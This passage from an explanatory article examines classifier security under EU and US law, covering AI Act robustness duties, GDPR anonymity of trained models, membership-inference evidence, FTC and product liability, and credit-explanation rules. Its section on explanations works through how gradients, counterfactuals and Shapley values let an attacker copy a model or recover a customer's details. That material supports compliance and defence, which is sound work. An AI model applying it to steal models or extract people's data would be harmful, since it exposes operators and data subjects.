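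The article doesn't define confidentiality attacks. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), includes model extraction, membership inference and model inversion among them. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which would exclude most mimicry. Its definition of model evasion is wider, covering any attack that changes correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider should use this wider definition when planning tests.

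Article 15 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The draft standard accepts that nobody can eliminate every risk. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

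Suppose adversarial training would lower the accuracy of a lender's classifier by five percentage points. Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy, so the lender could reasonably reject this defence, provided it had measured the loss and protected the classifier in another way, such as by checking applicants' stated incomes against payslips. A decision-tree service that accepts incomplete queries for no good reason would be much harder to justify, since rejecting them would have almost no downside.

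### Dates and standards

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore launch a loan classifier in November 2027 and stay exempt for years. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network would probably end the exemption, but routine monthly retraining probably wouldn't.

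The amendments also let some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. The manufacturer still has to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so this saves less work than it seems to.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The first such standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers quality management, so following it doesn't show that a classifier resists attacks.

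The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development after EN 18286 was published. Its contents may change, but the draft is already a useful checklist. It has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, on what the attacker knows, and on events that should trigger a new test. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote if the first round goes well and leaves comments for the next edition. The first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

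### When a trained model is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to more of these classifiers than the AI Act does, because it covers any use of personal data. If the trained model is itself personal data, the operator needs a legal basis to keep it or pass it on, and people whose data was used to train it may have rights over it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and that queries would reveal such data, intentionally or not. The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant". The assessment covers all means that the operator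 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time, available technology and other information they may have. A model on the open internet therefore needs tougher tests than one that only employees can reach.

The fraud company's 21 parameters would probably pass against outsiders, but the company itself is a harder case. Suppose a customer asks it to delete a payment, and it keeps the other 99,999 payments and the old model. If training reached the exact minimum, the company could calculate the deleted payment from what it kept. Retraining without that payment and deleting the old model would solve the problem, but the company might want to restore the old model after a poisoning attack.

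In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data from which names have been removed are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people involved. By that reasoning, a classifier could be anonymous for a merchant but personal data for the hospital that trained it.

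The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) adopt this relative approach. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* lists the draft's three criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another data set about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about that person. Learning that someone took part in a study of a rare disease would surely count as a specific and meaningful inference. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026.

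The European Commission has separately proposed writing its own version of the relative approach into the GDPR. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council rejected that version in a document of 20 February 2026. The proposal is easy to confuse with the July amendments to the AI Act because both are called a Digital Omnibus.

Courts have also disagreed about whether a model contains its training data, though so far mainly in copyright cases. *AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) contrasts two of them. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the training pictures. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics a language model had memorised were reproduced in its parameters. Neither court decided when a classifier is personal data, but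 the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's.

### Membership tests as evidence

Suppose an operator tests 10,000 training records and 10,000 comparable records that it held back from training. The attack flags 50 of the first group and 10 of the second. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the test is good evidence that the model reveals something about some of its training records.

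It is harder to judge whether the risk is insignificant, and the EDPB gives no threshold. In the test, 83% of the flagged records were members, but that figure would fall to about 5% if only 1% of a real attacker's candidates were members. The operator could then argue that such an attack exposes nobody in particular. Because the EDPB's standard applies to every person, a regulator should still ask whether the attack confidently identifies the same few people each time the operator repeats the training, whatever the average is.

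An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The EDPB accepts a model's resistance to well-known attacks as evidence only that it resists those attacks. If the operator tests a random 10,000 of its 100,000 records and can identify no one, up to 28 people in the other 90,000 could still be identifiable, at 95% confidence. Testing all 100,000 would remove that uncertainty, but a better attack might still succeed.

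It is also hard for an individual to prove that a company trained a model on their record. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), which the EDPB cites, that such a claim needs a known false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require comparable models trained without the record, which an outsider usually can't produce.

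A person who plans ahead can avoid this problem. A photographer could draw one of 1,000 faint patterns at random, add it to a picture before publishing it, and later test the classifier on versions of the picture with each pattern. If the classifier had not trained on the published picture, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that it responded most strongly to the published pattern. Even this result would only show that the company trained on the picture, which it might have had permission to do.

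### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has long applied this test to companies with poor computer security.

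Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate trickery is as "unfair" as inadequate security, because an attacker can get the same result by fooling a system as by breaking into it. They also argue that companies would have too little reason to prevent such attacks if the FTC ignored them. They suggest a separate category of unfairness for systems that can't withstand known attacks, so that the FTC could act without calling every trick a hack. For example, it could act against the maker of a camera that is fooled by unusual make-up without treating the traveller wearing it as a hacker.

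The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid supports part of this argument. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had unfairly failed to prevent harm from face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the settlement banned the chain for five years from using the technology for security. The case shows that the FTC can treat a classifier's errors as unfair. Because nobody had hacked the system or tried to fool it, the case doesn't show how much resistance to attack the agency would require.

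IntelliVision advertised that a photo or video could not fool its face recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and in January 2025 finalised an order that forbids it from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing. Later that year the agency finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a classifier that detects AI-written text, although a test on general text found 53%.

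Both cases were based on deception, so they concerned what the companies had claimed rather than how secure their products were. A company that made no such claims would not be liable on this theory but could still be accused of unfairness. Calo and colleagues' argument is strongest where a known attack is easy to prevent. It is much weaker where the only defence would make the classifier wrong more often for everybody, because the legal test takes benefits into account. The FTC has also become more cautious about burdening AI companies, which is partly why it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025.

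### Product liability

A person injured by a defective product can sue its maker. In many US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable risk of harm. If a car crashes because its classifier misread a defaced stop sign, the injured person might argue that the manufacturer should have designed the car to check the classifier's output against a map of known stop signs. The manufacturer would reply that the vandal caused the crash. That defence weakens as researchers publish more attacks on road signs, because the vandalism becomes easier to foresee.

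In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a car on Autopilot drove through a junction with a stop sign. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Nobody had tampered with the sign, but the verdict shows that another person's serious mistake doesn't necessarily clear the manufacturer. But in most states product liability doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a merchant that accepted a stolen card would have to rely on its contract with the fraud-detection company.

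The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim just because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged private property and lost private data, but not a merchant's lost revenue.

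### How explanations help an attacker

An operator may choose or be required to explain its classifier's answers. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that exploit such explanations. The most revealing kind of explanation is the gradient, which shows how fast the classifier's score changes as each feature changes.

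Copying the fraud company's logistic model takes 21 queries if each returns only a score, but one query is enough if it also returns the gradient. The gradient for each feature is p(1 − p) times that feature's weight, where p is the score. If a payment scores 0.88 and the gradient for the amount is 0.0317 per hundred dollars, the weight on the amount is 0.0317 / (0.88 × 0.12), or 0.30. The other 19 weights can be calculated the same way, and the constant then follows from the weights and the score.

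*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. Under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of features. The number of label queries must grow at least as fast as h times the number of features, because labels carry so little information. The table includes one experiment from this paper and one from the paper that introduced MEGEX, a method that copies a classifier without any original data.

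| Target | Goal | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features (the example) | Exact copy | 1 query | 21 queries, with scores |
| Small network for handwritten digits (Milli and colleagues) | 95% accuracy | 10 queries | 1,000 queries, labels only |
| Network for CIFAR-10 photographs (MEGEX) | 81% accuracy | 2.5 million queries | 20 million queries, with scores |

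For two larger image networks, Milli and colleagues still found a roughly tenfold saving. Smoothing the gradients before releasing them helped protect some of MEGEX's targets but not others.

Companies are more likely to give customers counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would have received a different answer. For a linear model, the nearest such input lies on the decision boundary, in the direction set by the weights. Subtracting it from the original input gives the weights up to a common factor, and setting w·x + b to zero at the new point gives b. A single explanation lets an attacker predict every label, whereas an attacker who sees only labels needs hundreds of queries. Oksuz and colleagues discuss a study that used counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding needs.

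Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In one study, an attack that used the distance between a record and its counterfactual identified 5.1% of members of the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%, on a set of home-loan data. The same attack did barely better than guessing on several other combinations of data and method. Even when researchers disguised a classifier's scores, attacks that used its unaltered explanations still separated members from non-members well.

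An explanation can even expose someone who was never in the training data. Shapley values, a common kind of explanation, divide a score among the features. In a linear model, a feature's share is usually its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the payment amount contributes 0.9 to the score, its weight is 0.3 per $100 and the average payment is $100, then the payment was $400. Anyone who copies the model and obtains another customer's explanation can recover that customer's details this way. Private training doesn't prevent this, because the customer's record isn't part of the training data.

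### What credit law requires

US law requires operators to disclose much less detail than these attacks use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender needn't say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the lender used a credit score from a reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to that score and the main factors behind it. A shop that declines one card payment as suspicious usually doesn't have to give such a notice.

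The EU's GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might comply by stating how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). The EU's new consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, also let borrowers request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and have a person review it.

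Operators can still withhold some information. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that general economic statistics used in a credit score are not the applicant's personal data, though the score is. The court did not decide whether the duty to explain automated decisions might still require the company to disclose those statistics, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026).

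### Giving reasons without giving away the model

The conflict between explaining decisions and protecting the model is smaller than it seems from the attacks, because neither US nor EU law requires a lender to return gradients for whatever input an outsider sends. Applicants are entitled to an explanation of the actual decision on their application. A lender can therefore limit explanations to applicants whose identity it has checked, and limit developers' tools such as gradients to its own staff.

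The form of the explanation also affects how much it reveals about the model. Choosing four reasons out of 20 conveys at most about 12 bits of information, whereas 20 precise gradients can convey around 1,000. Where the applicant needs a counterfactual, the lender can round it in the direction that keeps it true. If an extra €2,317 of annual income would have changed the decision, the lender can truthfully say that €2,500 would have been enough. It should give the same answer to repeated requests, since several different counterfactuals would reveal more of the decision boundary.

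Adding random noise to explanations is a poor alternative. It may produce a false reason, which breaks the law, and it may not stop the attack. In one study, disturbing the explanations changed the copied classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Clipping and masking explanations worked better against membership inference, cutting leakage by 46.5% to 95% in another study. Withholding explanations isn't a complete defence either, because an attacker can estimate some of them from the classifier's ordinary answers.

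To measure the added risk, a tester should run the same attack with and without the explanations, keeping the number of queries and everything else fixed. If the copy made without explanations is almost as good, as it often will be for a small linear model, the lender gains little by making its reasons vaguer.

### Records to keep

An operator that can't document its precautions may lose a case even if it took them. The EDPB says an authority may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule if it can't confirm from the records that the operator took effective measures to make its model anonymous.

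| Record | What to include | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Model version, tester, date, attacker's knowledge, queries, all results | Showing that protection was appropriate |
| Access logs | Account, time, input, answer and any explanation | Finding copying spread over several accounts |
| Data provenance | Source, date, who set the label, file fingerprint, legal basis | Removing poisoned records and answering requests from individuals |
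| Incident reports | Versions affected, when staff noticed, harm, repairs, who was told | Meeting deadlines and defending claims |

The test records should include attacks that succeeded, since records of only failed attacks suggest weak testing. The EDPB also recommends recording the ratio of training data to parameters. The operator should restrict access to these files, because an attacker could learn from a good test report which attacks work.

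Access logs are themselves a risk because they contain customers' details, and stored explanations can reveal more. The operator should encrypt these records, limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years.

Under the GDPR, an operator must normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The AI Act will generally allow up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. The theft of a copy of a classifier may be a reportable breach under the GDPR, but only if the classifier is personal data rather than anonymous. Seventy-two hours is too short to start working that out, so the operator should assess each model before releasing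 it.

US lenders must generally keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant of the decision. A lender that retrains its classifier every month will have used about 25 versions in that time. To answer a complaint, it needs to know which version refused the applicant and be able to run that version again.
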